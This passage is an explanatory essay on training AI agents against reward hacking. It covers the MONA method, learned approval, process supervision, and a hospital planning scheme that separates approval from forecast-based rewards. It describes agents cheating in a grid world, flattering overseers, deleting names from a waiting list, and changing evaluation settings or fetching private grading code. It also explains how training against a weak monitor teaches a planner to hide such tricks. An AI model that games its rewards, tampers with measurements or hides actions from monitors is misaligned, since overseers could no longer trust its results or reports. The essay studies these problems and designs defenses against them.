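### The costs of foresight, and a later test

MONA gives up good strategies that an overseer can't recognize in advance. It also does nothing about tricks that fit within a single step. A model can still be rewarded for flattering the overseer or making a bad step sound useful. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks they expected developers to detect and correct.

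MONA also needs a source of approval. Heath (2026) returned to the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model of it, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

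This is weak evidence about learned approval in either direction, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps instead of about a million and mostly ran each version once. The agent also failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

The underlying argument is older than MONA. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which would choose actions an overseer would approve of. Process supervision, which Uesato and colleagues studied in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning instead of only on the final answer. MONA goes further. It prevents rewards for later steps from influencing earlier steps, and it does not use results to judge which steps were good.

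Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that short-sighted training might not produce a short-sighted model, because the model could learn to pursue longer-term goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their method removes a reward for long-term tricks, but the model might still attempt them for other reasons.

### Persuasion and tampering

The earlier experiments showed that approval rewards encourage persuasion. Rewarding outcomes instead gives agents a reason to tamper with the result itself or with its measurement, for example by deleting names from a waiting list. According to OpenAI, some of its agents that were scored on results changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in 2026.

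Persuasion requires an approver who can't check the plan, and most approvers can't. It has to work before the decision, through a report that someone can keep and reread. A proposer can tamper only if it has access to the result or its records, but the opportunity can last until the final measurement, which for the hospital comes two years later.

A hospital can deny a proposer access to its systems more easily than it can make its managers impossible to persuade. Outcome rewards are therefore the safer choice for a proposer that only submits a report, but a poor choice for an agent that also runs the booking system.

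### Approval for permission, forecasts for pay

A designer can combine the two by using approval only to decide what happens and forecasts to decide the rewards. For the hospital, this could work as follows:

1. A planning model submits plans.
2. A separate forecasting model predicts the result of each plan, and the planner's reward is the predicted value.
3. Managers decide which plan to carry out. Their decision doesn't change the planner's reward.
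4. The forecaster earns an accuracy score when the results arrive, with some pilots or random adoptions to test its forecasts of rejected plans.

Every plan now has a reward on the day the planner submits it, whether or not the hospital adopts it. The planner gains nothing by tampering with results later, because its reward is already fixed. This setup resembles MONA with a trained forecaster as the overseer.

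The planner can still learn which plans the forecaster overrates, as it could with a simulator. The forecaster may also favor a bad plan because it correctly predicts that the plan will score well. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if a prediction market supplied the approval, traders might notice a trick, correctly expect it to earn a high reward and bid the price up. Similarly, a forecaster that predicts the length of the waiting list would favor a plan to delete names from it.

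The managers can refuse that plan, but lowering the planner's reward as well would teach it to hide the deletions, since a hidden deletion would get both the high forecast and the managers' approval. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. If refusals don't affect the reward, the planner may keep suggesting deletions, but it gains no reward by disguising them. The better correction is to have the forecaster predict the result of an independent audit of how many patients received treatment.

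The forecaster needs similar protection. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate frozen model determines what happened. It has access to later news but not to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise that the forecaster can't exploit. The hospital's forecaster should also have no access to patient records after the decision and no role in carrying out the plan.

More generally, the hospital should leave out of a model's reward anything the model could alter after the decision. If a vendor's agent runs the booking system, the reward can't include the length of the waiting list, but it might still include a survey of patients by an outside body. If an agent controls most of the work, there may be almost nothing left to reward. The hospital would then have to give the work to a separate agent, or judge each step in advance and accept that some good ideas will look like mistakes.
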